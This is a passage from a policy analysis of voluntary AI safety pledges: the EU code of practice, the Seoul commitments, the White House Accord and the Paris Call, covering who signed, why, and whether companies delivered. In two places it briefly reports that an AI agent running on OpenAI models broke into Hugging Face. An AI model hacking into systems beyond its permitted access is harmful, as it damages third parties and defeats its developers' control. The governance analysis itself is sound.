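The expected fine is much lower than the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, the fine must be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. Suppose signing the code would cut the company's chance of a fine from 4% to 2% a year. Signing would then save an average of €60 million a year if the fine were always the maximum, but only €3 million if it were a twentieth of that, or €150 million. These probabilities are invented, and the Commission hasn't had the power to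 fine for long enough to provide better ones.

Even €60 million is only 0.06% of this company's turnover. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which could matter more than the fine. If products that depend on the model earn €2 billion a year in the EU, each month without them costs about €167 million in revenue. A company that believes signing makes an interruption less likely has a stronger reason to sign than the fine alone gives it.

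Refusing to sign also increases a provider's risk of being fined. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model, and non-signatories can expect more of these requests.

The maximum fine depends on a company's total turnover, including turnover unrelated to AI. Companies with large advertising businesses, such as Google and Meta, therefore face larger potential fines than a start-up with an equally capable model. If legal exposure decided which companies signed, Meta would have been among the most eager, but it did not sign.

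### Concessions before the deadline

The Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025. In the months before that, both the text and the terms around it changed in the companies' favour. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google welcomed the chance to comment and said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's "innovation and economic goals" than the initial version. This is good evidence that the code became easier for at least one large developer to accept. But Google did not name the changes, so its statement doesn't show which of them, if any, led it to sign.

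Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft already recognised the code as a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. The final version added a promise to concentrate enforcement on whether signatories were following the code. It also spelled out that companies outside the code would have to report their measures and might get more requests for information. The Commission made these changes just before it published the first list of signatories. It may only have been clarifying its plans, but the changes gave companies a new reason to sign.

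Other concessions may have made the Act easier to comply with, but they gave companies no reason to join the code because they applied whether or not a company signed. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance, and need not retrain them where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. The AI Office also promised to take into account that outside evaluators of AI models are still few and use inconsistent methods.

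### Four answers to the same offer

OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three chapters. OpenAI described the code as a practical way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A year later, as enforcement approached, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work lined up with the code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026).

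Google also signed all three chapters, but said publicly that it was worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. It signed "with the hope" that the code, as applied, would give Europeans prompt access to AI tools, and promised to work with the AI Office to keep the code proportionate. A company that expects to disagree with a regulator about how to apply a code has a reason to join the group that discusses it.

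xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. In the statement that The Decoder quotes, it supported the portion of the Act and code that promotes AI safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

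Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that Meta argued that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI.

Google, xAI and Meta made much the same complaint but reached three different decisions, either because they gave the complaint different weight or because of some other difference between them.

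### What might explain the difference

xAI gave copyright as its reason for not signing the whole code. This is plausible, because a developer that has trained its models on disputed material may not want to adopt a detailed copyright policy and then have a regulator monitor it. But xAI also left out the transparency chapter, and Google signed the copyright chapter despite objecting to it. Copyright alone can't explain Meta's refusal to sign either, since Meta could have signed the other two chapters if copyright had been its only objection.

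When the companies were deciding whether to sign, Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had built much of its AI strategy on open-weight releases. It published the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, so that others could download and run them. A developer can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people hold, which makes ongoing duties harder to meet. The Act also exempts some free and open-source models from some of its duties, so a company that expected the exemption would gain less from the code.

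The exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence also doesn't qualify if it requires large users to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences did. Mistral AI, Google and IBM have also published model weights, and all three signed the code in full. Open weights might have made signing less attractive to Meta, but they didn't prevent it from signing.

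A developer that already does most of what the safety chapter requires has little extra work when it signs. This probably helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic signed, since both had published safety frameworks before the code existed. It also means the signatories may have been more careful than other developers from the start. The explanation fits Meta less well, because Meta declined to sign even though it had already promised to publish its own framework under the Seoul commitments of 2024.

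Dependence on the EU market gives a company a strong reason to obey the Act, but a weaker reason to choose the code as the way to do so. OpenAI's wish to expand in Europe suggests that access to the market matters, but Meta, which has a very large European business, refused to sign and kept the right to operate there.

A company that wanted the US administration's favour might have stayed out. When the first signatures appeared, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed despite this criticism. American pressure could still have made signing less valuable by making fines on American companies less likely. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google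 under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the US government review its models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. Dislike of the EU cannot explain that. The European Commission also lists Meta as a signatory of another voluntary code under the same EU law, the 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content. That autumn, Meta and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*.

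These choices suggest that Meta objects more to outside scrutiny of how it develops its models than to voluntary codes or EU codes. Its refusal to sign the safety chapter, which xAI accepted, also fits this reading. But this is an inference from a few decisions made at different times and under different pressures. Meta may instead have calculated that it could satisfy the Act at lower cost in its own way, and that signing would give the Commission a checklist to use against it.

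No major Chinese developer has signed either. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories. Their reasons are unclear. They may sell too little in the EU to need a smoother relationship with its regulator, or they may not want to give a foreign authority detailed information about their models. Like Meta, they must still obey the Act for any model they place on the EU market, but their absence from the code means that the AI Office has less regular contact with the developers of some of the most widely used open-weight models.

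### Who has joined and left

The European Commission published the names of 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. A later version of its page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 28 companies that had signed the full code, plus xAI, which had signed only part of it. The latest version lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI.

Eight companies, none of them a frontier developer, disappeared from the signatory list between its last two versions: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, joined. The Commission's page lists no reason for the changes. The eight may have withdrawn, which the code allows, or they may have closed, changed their names or turned out not to supply general-purpose models.

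The number of full signatories therefore fell by a quarter, but the code lost no visible influence over the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all stayed. The total is a poor measure of the safety chapter's coverage, because most signatories do not build models with systemic risk. They can sign the chapter, but the Act does not impose the corresponding duties on them. Meta's signature would add more to the chapter's coverage than the return of all eight companies that left.

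### After enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from model providers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. It also opened channels for staff and for companies that build on a model to report violations (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These reports could reveal breaches inside a company that the AI Office would otherwise miss.

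The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, infers from the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If so, the office is using the code to assess even the companies that rejected it. Companies then gain less by refusing to sign, though they can still argue that their own measures achieve the same result.

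Companies that sign the code still face difficult questions from the Commission. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. These requests do not show that the Commission has broken its promise of lighter supervision, because serious incidents would attract attention anyway, and nobody outside the AI Office can compare how many questions signatories and non-signatories receive.

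How much the new powers encourage companies to join depends on whether companies expect the Commission to use those powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more. A small office has good reason to prefer signatories, which describe their measures in a familiar format, and to focus its investigations on a few large developers. But it may also have to take companies at their word. Uuk summarises an open letter that objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and urges the EU to develop ways to check them.

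The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change this timetable or the maximum fine for model providers. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were still under negotiation, noted that this delay did not directly affect the powers over model providers.

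The amendments did expand the AI Office's role. It is now solely responsible for supervising any AI system whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The National Law Review adds that this responsibility extends to certain AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A company such as Meta, which puts assistants based on its own models into its social networks, will therefore deal with the AI Office about its products as well as its models, which makes a good relationship with the office more valuable.

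So far this has not persuaded the holdouts. Soares reported that on the eve of enforcement Meta had still not signed and xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and the Commission's latest list shows the same. Both can still sign the full code at any time, because it has no closing date. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and whenever it updates the text it will invite the signatories to sign the new version, so they will have to decide again too.

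## The Seoul commitments: easy to sign, uneven to keep

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Unlike the EU code, which helps companies comply with a law that applies to them anyway, the commitments were not backed by any law. Signing brought no lighter supervision or market access, so companies gained mainly a better reputation and some goodwill from the governments that had asked them to sign. This makes the commitments a useful test of how far concern for reputation can persuade companies to join, and whether it makes them keep their promises afterwards.

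### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments secured the commitments and announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first 16 signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, lists four companies that joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

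Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks from its models, in time for the next summit in France. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The company also had to explain how it chose them and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

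AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) leaves most of the decisions to the company. Each company sets its own thresholds and consults outsiders "as appropriate". It may withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to society, and it may change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind can argue that they don't apply to anything it builds. The text doesn't appoint anyone to check whether companies keep the commitments, or set a penalty for those that don't.

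### Why companies from six countries could sign

Companies from six countries could all accept the same text partly because it doesn't require any of them to answer to a foreign government. A company that shares information too sensitive to publish does so with "trusted actors", including its home government. Its thresholds should fit the international agreements its home government has joined. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, could therefore sign without agreeing to show British or American officials anything it wouldn't show the public.

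On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed in a ministers' statement to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, but China did not join them, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The company commitments required no common threshold, so a Chinese company could accept them while its government stayed out of the ministers' statement. The company commitments show the same exchange of depth for breadth that Downs and colleagues described in treaties, because the flexible wording that made them acceptable in six countries also made them weak.

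Zhipu (Z.ai) may have signed to appear on a list beside Google and OpenAI, which benefits a developer with ambitions abroad, although it has not given this as its reason. Its later conduct suggests that it cares how outsiders see its attitude to safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading companies, four of them Asian or European. Of those four, only Z.ai answered the index's survey. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No corporate leader at the other eight companies signed. But Z.ai has still not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

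### Credit first, delivery later

On the first day, companies got credit for signing. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the agreement "a world first", and the government's announcement included praise from academics and safety groups as well as statements from the companies. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. The head of the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research organisation, said the institute firmly believed in secure AI. Neither organisation had published a safety framework by December 2025.

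The hosts praised the signatories despite recent reason for caution. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let the British safety institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not provided the access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A government hosting a summit wants signatures to announce, so it has little incentive to withhold praise until companies keep their promises.

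METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks who has published. Its list, combined with the dates of the individual documents, gives the following picture.

| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Published a draft by March 2025 and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
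| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

So twelve of the 20 signatories produced a framework. Using evidence up to June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had not produced one. Its index doesn't cover the other four companies in the last row of the table.

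Reputation explains part of this pattern well. At least six companies have behaved like a developer in the ten-developer example that benefits just from signing and so skips the work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added new organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before frameworks were due. Two of the four late joiners had not delivered a framework by the end of 2025.

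Credit for signing was probably not the only motive, because many companies went on to do the work. Three of the companies that signed at Seoul already had a framework, and seven of the other 13 later published one. Six of those seven (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) published a framework or a draft in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Some might have written one anyway, since other developers were doing so and laws were on the way, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The most likely explanation is that the deadline brought each company public attention a second time, and that the companies receiving the most attention met it.

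All three Chinese signatories are among the companies that failed to publish a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's guidance to its graders, Chinese developers work under mandatory rules, while the practice of publishing one's own safety policy developed in the United States and Europe. A Chinese company might therefore think that satisfying its regulator is enough. This doesn't excuse the missing documents, because the commitments asked for a public framework, but it is a possible reason for them other than contempt for the promise.

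Mistral's case is odder. It has signed the EU code in full, and the code requires developers of models with systemic risk to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. If Mistral has such a model, it may have written a framework for the AI Office even though it never published one for the summit.

The companies that fell short faced no formal consequences beyond some bad publicity, and they stayed on the official list. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project announced that most of the original signatories had failed to keep at least part of the promise, and it named Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta and xAI had published documents by then, so the group was judging what the documents contained as well as whether they existed.

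### What the scores measure

Three groups have scored companies on their safety policies or on how well they kept their pledges. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a French non-profit. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' overall safety practices. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on an older pledge, eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024.

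| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the score | The text of each framework | Safety practice as a whole | Public evidence of delivery on the White House commitments |
| Companies | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Criteria | 65, weighted | 37 indicators in six areas | A rubric covering the eight commitments |
| Result | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), median 18% | F (Mistral) to C+ (Anthropic) | 83% for the top company (OpenAI), average just over half |

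These scores measure different things, so they can't be combined or compared, and both could be accurate. OpenAI's 83% is for publicly showing that it kept its commitments to the White House. Its 33% from Stelling and colleagues is for how closely the wording of its framework approaches the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Stelling and colleagues scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100%, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They gave lower marks for wording such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". The Seoul text says that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a company can have published on time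 and still not have done what it promised.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so Stelling and colleagues argue that companies could do much better without inventing anything. In governance, the same calculation gives 75%, against a median score of 20%. Other industries already know how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit, so technical difficulty is a weak reason for leaving these out.

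Scores based on documents can mislead, because a company with good practices can score badly for a thin document, while one that does little can score well for a well-written one. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of its hacking ability, but the final version dropped them. The study also discloses a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

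The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade evidence from public documents, news reports and a company survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and not all graded every area. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several graders share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. The index also draws on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on frameworks, so it only partly corroborates the findings of Stelling and colleagues.

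Those framework grades suggest that outside judges treat a company that signs and fails to deliver no worse than one that never signed, so signing has almost no downside. Z.ai signed at Seoul and Alibaba did not, neither has published a framework, and both received a D−. Mistral signed, DeepSeek did not, and both received an F. But these are only two pairs, and the graders were assessing the quality of risk management, not whether companies had kept their promises.

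Wang and colleagues found that, of the White House commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. This fits the idea that companies neglect promises that outsiders can't check. But the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to reveal their defences to thieves, so a low score could reflect either poor security or secrecy.

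Voluntary schemes that require more work up front seem to divide companies more sharply than the Seoul commitments did. Since February 2025, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process has invited developers to answer a long questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Companies join by answering the questionnaire, so they cannot get credit for joining before they do the work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral all signed at Seoul, but according to the Future of Life Institute, only the first three had taken part in the questionnaire by June 2026.

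### A similar pledge at home

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body closely linked to China's industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and support safety research. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, none of which is on the Seoul list. METR links to an analysis by the American think tank Carnegie Endowment of how closely the Chinese commitments mirror the Seoul ones.

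If companies that stayed out of one pledge accepted a similar one seven months later, the content probably didn't keep them away. Who asked them to sign may have mattered more. A Chinese company that signs at the invitation of a body close to its own ministry pleases the government that regulates it. Signing for Britain and South Korea helps it less at home and could look like deference to foreigners.

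The comparison has weaknesses. The British and South Korean governments may never have invited these companies, and DeepSeek was little known outside China in May 2024. The two texts are similar but not identical, and Chinese developers had become much more prominent by the end of the year. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also show that a foreign convenor did not keep every Chinese company out. The safest reading is that a domestic convenor brought in companies that a foreign one had not, either because it was more persuasive or because no one else had invited them.

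A more recent example supports the same point, but more weakly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-based organisation, had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. Of these companies, only MiniMax had joined the Seoul commitments. The report calls for countries to coordinate so that they can check and compare how far safety commitments are carried out. But contributing to the report did not commit the companies to anything, and it includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any institution involved.

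### Whether weak pledges are worth having

Critics of pledges like Seoul's argue that a promise with no penalty for breaking it changes nothing and may do harm, because it lets companies look responsible and makes legislation seem less urgent. Mengesha uses the economics term "cheap talk" for announcements that require the speaker to give up nothing and that nobody expects the speaker to honour. The Midas Project complains that companies profit from "the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through.

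The best evidence for this view comes from the companies that did deliver. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Such a pledge was near the core of the Seoul text, which commits companies in the extreme case not to develop a model at all. Because the text also lets companies revise their approach, each could claim it was still keeping its word, and nobody has the authority to rule otherwise. Published frameworks can also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy up to November 2026, five of them from that year. Frequent revision may reflect learning, but Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders can't easily tell learning from retreat without a record of the changes and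 the reasons for them.

Defenders reply that a weak pledge still creates a standard that others can use. On the day of the signing, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The Midas Project, METR and SaferAI later built lists or assessments around the Seoul promise, and its fixed deadline let them name the companies that had missed it. It is less clear whether this changed what companies did. METR's list of companies that had not published a framework contained the same six names in March 2025 and in December, so none of the six had published one after nine months of public listing.

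Companies that care more about their reputation may respond to grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that few were interested in answering the institute's survey at first, but that it was now affecting discussions inside companies. He has an obvious interest in believing this. Five of nine companies answered in 2026. xAI, which had taken part before, did not, and its grade fell.

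The evidence that legislators copy pledges is stronger. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. The EU code also calls for a framework, and the Future of Life Institute lists related laws in New York and Illinois. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe a few jurisdictions turning voluntary practices into legal requirements. Some supporters had hoped for this from the start. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said at the signing that the commitments would help to lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

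Pledges are also modelled on earlier ones. The Seoul text lists eight best practices, from testing models for severe threats to protecting their weights, that repeat the eight White House commitments almost item for item. Promises that an American administration had obtained from mostly American companies thus reached companies in four more countries (France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China) within a year.

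It is harder to show that the laws depended on the Seoul pledge. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, so legislators could have taken the idea from them. The pledge probably helped by getting more companies to write frameworks. A lawmaker who wants to require frameworks can more easily answer the objection that they are impractical when a dozen companies have written one than when three have.

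Turning frameworks into law may also change what companies put in them. A company that publishes a detailed framework under a voluntary pledge gets credit for it and risks some embarrassment if it breaks its word. If developers can be fined for violating their own frameworks, each precise commitment adds to their legal risk, and the easiest way to comply is to promise less. California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for a large developer, so the effect there may be slight. A legislature that raised the penalty without specifying what a framework must contain would give companies a stronger reason to be vague.

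## Paris and Washington, autumn 2026: two pledges with different signatories

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI all accepted the Seoul commitments, but they split over two more voluntary pledges in autumn 2026. On 29 September, six of the nine signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 9 November, four of the nine signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, alongside governments and research groups. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

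The accord is American rather than international, but it makes a useful contrast. The two pledges came six weeks apart and partly overlap in content, and neither carries a penalty. The difference in signatories therefore probably owes a good deal to who asked the companies to sign and what else each company wanted at the time.

### The White House Accord

The accord began with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported this, and *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) combines that story with a later report from Politico. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat together at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang,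 the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump the following week. Huang helped gather support, and two of Politico's five sources said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text. The sources are all unnamed and Meta declined to comment, but the two outlets' accounts agree.

The text is about a page long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the text's four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company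 fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The company or its contractors do all of this checking, and none of the terms that reporters have described requires a company to show an auditor's findings to a regulator or the public. Trump promised reporters some oversight from outside the companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and of a person to oversee the agreement. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that he planned to name an "AI czar" by the end of that week. Accounts of the accord's terms do not mention these promises.

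A company that ignores the accord breaks no law. Trump called it "morally binding", but Stan points out that it sets no penalties and no timeline. The accord is easier to check than much of the Seoul text, because a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor and set up a board committee. But without a deadline like Seoul's, a signatory that has done nothing can always say the work is under way.

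### The Paris text and its qualifiers

President Macron hosted the Paris meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, some by video. The declaration does not identify its drafters, though French officials presumably had the largest role. The copies that governments put online differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, includes "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the word is missing from the same sentence in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). This could be a copying error or a sign that the wording was still changing on the day.

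Unlike the accord, the Paris Call assigns duties to governments as well as companies. Signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to the principle that everyone involved in AI is accountable for their own part in it, and to sharing information about incidents. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), qualifies nearly every duty that would burden developers.

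| Wording | What it lets a signatory avoid |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose "known risks" | Disclosing a danger that it never tested for |
| They support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Outside testing of a model that it considers low-risk |
| They do so "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | Giving evaluators more access than it gives them already |
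| They can shut down model operations "within their control" | Responsibility for copies that other people have downloaded or stolen |
| Shutdown mechanisms include "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" | Building a full off switch, if it can restrict the model instead |
| Signatories publish "non-sensitive findings" from evaluations | Publishing any result that it decides is sensitive |
| They comply with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise | Meeting any standard where the authorities have none |
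| Developers are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure | Having one by any particular date |
| Signatories "recognize the value" of better arrangements for sharing incident reports | Reporting any particular incident |

Some of these qualifiers are reasonable. Without the words "within their control", Mistral AI and other developers of open-weight models could not keep the promise. Even with those words, the promise can cover what a model does on someone else's system. When an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the models were presumably still running where OpenAI could stop them.

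The two "appropriate" clauses are harder to defend, because the developer judges what is appropriate. They and the phrase "existing practices" allow a company that lets nobody test its models to go on as before. The phrase "known risks" creates a worse incentive, since a company that tests less will have less to disclose.

The larger gap is in the shutdown promise. Developers must be able to stop a model, but the text doesn't specify when they must do so. The Seoul commitments at least required each company to set its own thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, also notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk.

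The commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" is the most strongly worded sentence, but it may add the least. Companies must already follow any standard that a national authority has made compulsory, and the commitment has no effect where there is no standard. It could still matter for standards that an authority recognises but does not make compulsory.

Other parts are firmer. The shutdown mechanisms must cover training and internal use, so they apply to unreleased systems. Signatories agree to publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Governments commit to offering confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation, a promise with fewer escape clauses than any the developers make.

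The declaration leaves checking to national authorities and "credible, competent and independent" third parties. It sets up no secretariat, schedules no review and provides no penalty. Signatories agree only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". Nichols (2026) observes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. A company that breaks them risks only the kind of bad publicity that followed Seoul.

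### Who signed

The official lists of Paris signatories differ. The Canadian list, dated 9 November, has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, with a note that the statement is open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, the latest official one, is dated 10 November and adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

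The missing company is Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, which disappeared from the list when Japan was added. Neither government explains the change. Sakana AI may have withdrawn, been left out by mistake, or been mistakenly replaced with Japan. The Dutch page gives 9 November as the signing date for everyone, so the three extra governments may have signed that day but been left off the first list.

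The table uses the Dutch list for Paris, and the reports by Stan and by Rugaber and colleagues for Washington.

| Company | White House Accord, 29 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Signed | Not signed |
| xAI | Signed | Not signed |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Not signed; Satya Nadella, its chief executive, attended the lunch | Signed |
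| Amazon | Not signed; Jeff Bezos, its founder, attended the lunch | Not signed |
| Mistral AI | Not signed | Signed |

A blank in the Paris column does not necessarily mean that a company refused to sign. Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Amazon may have declined, may not have been invited, or may still be deciding, since the list remains open. Microsoft and Amazon each had a representative present in Washington. Mistral, a French company, had no obvious reason to be there.

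### Washington's hold over American developers

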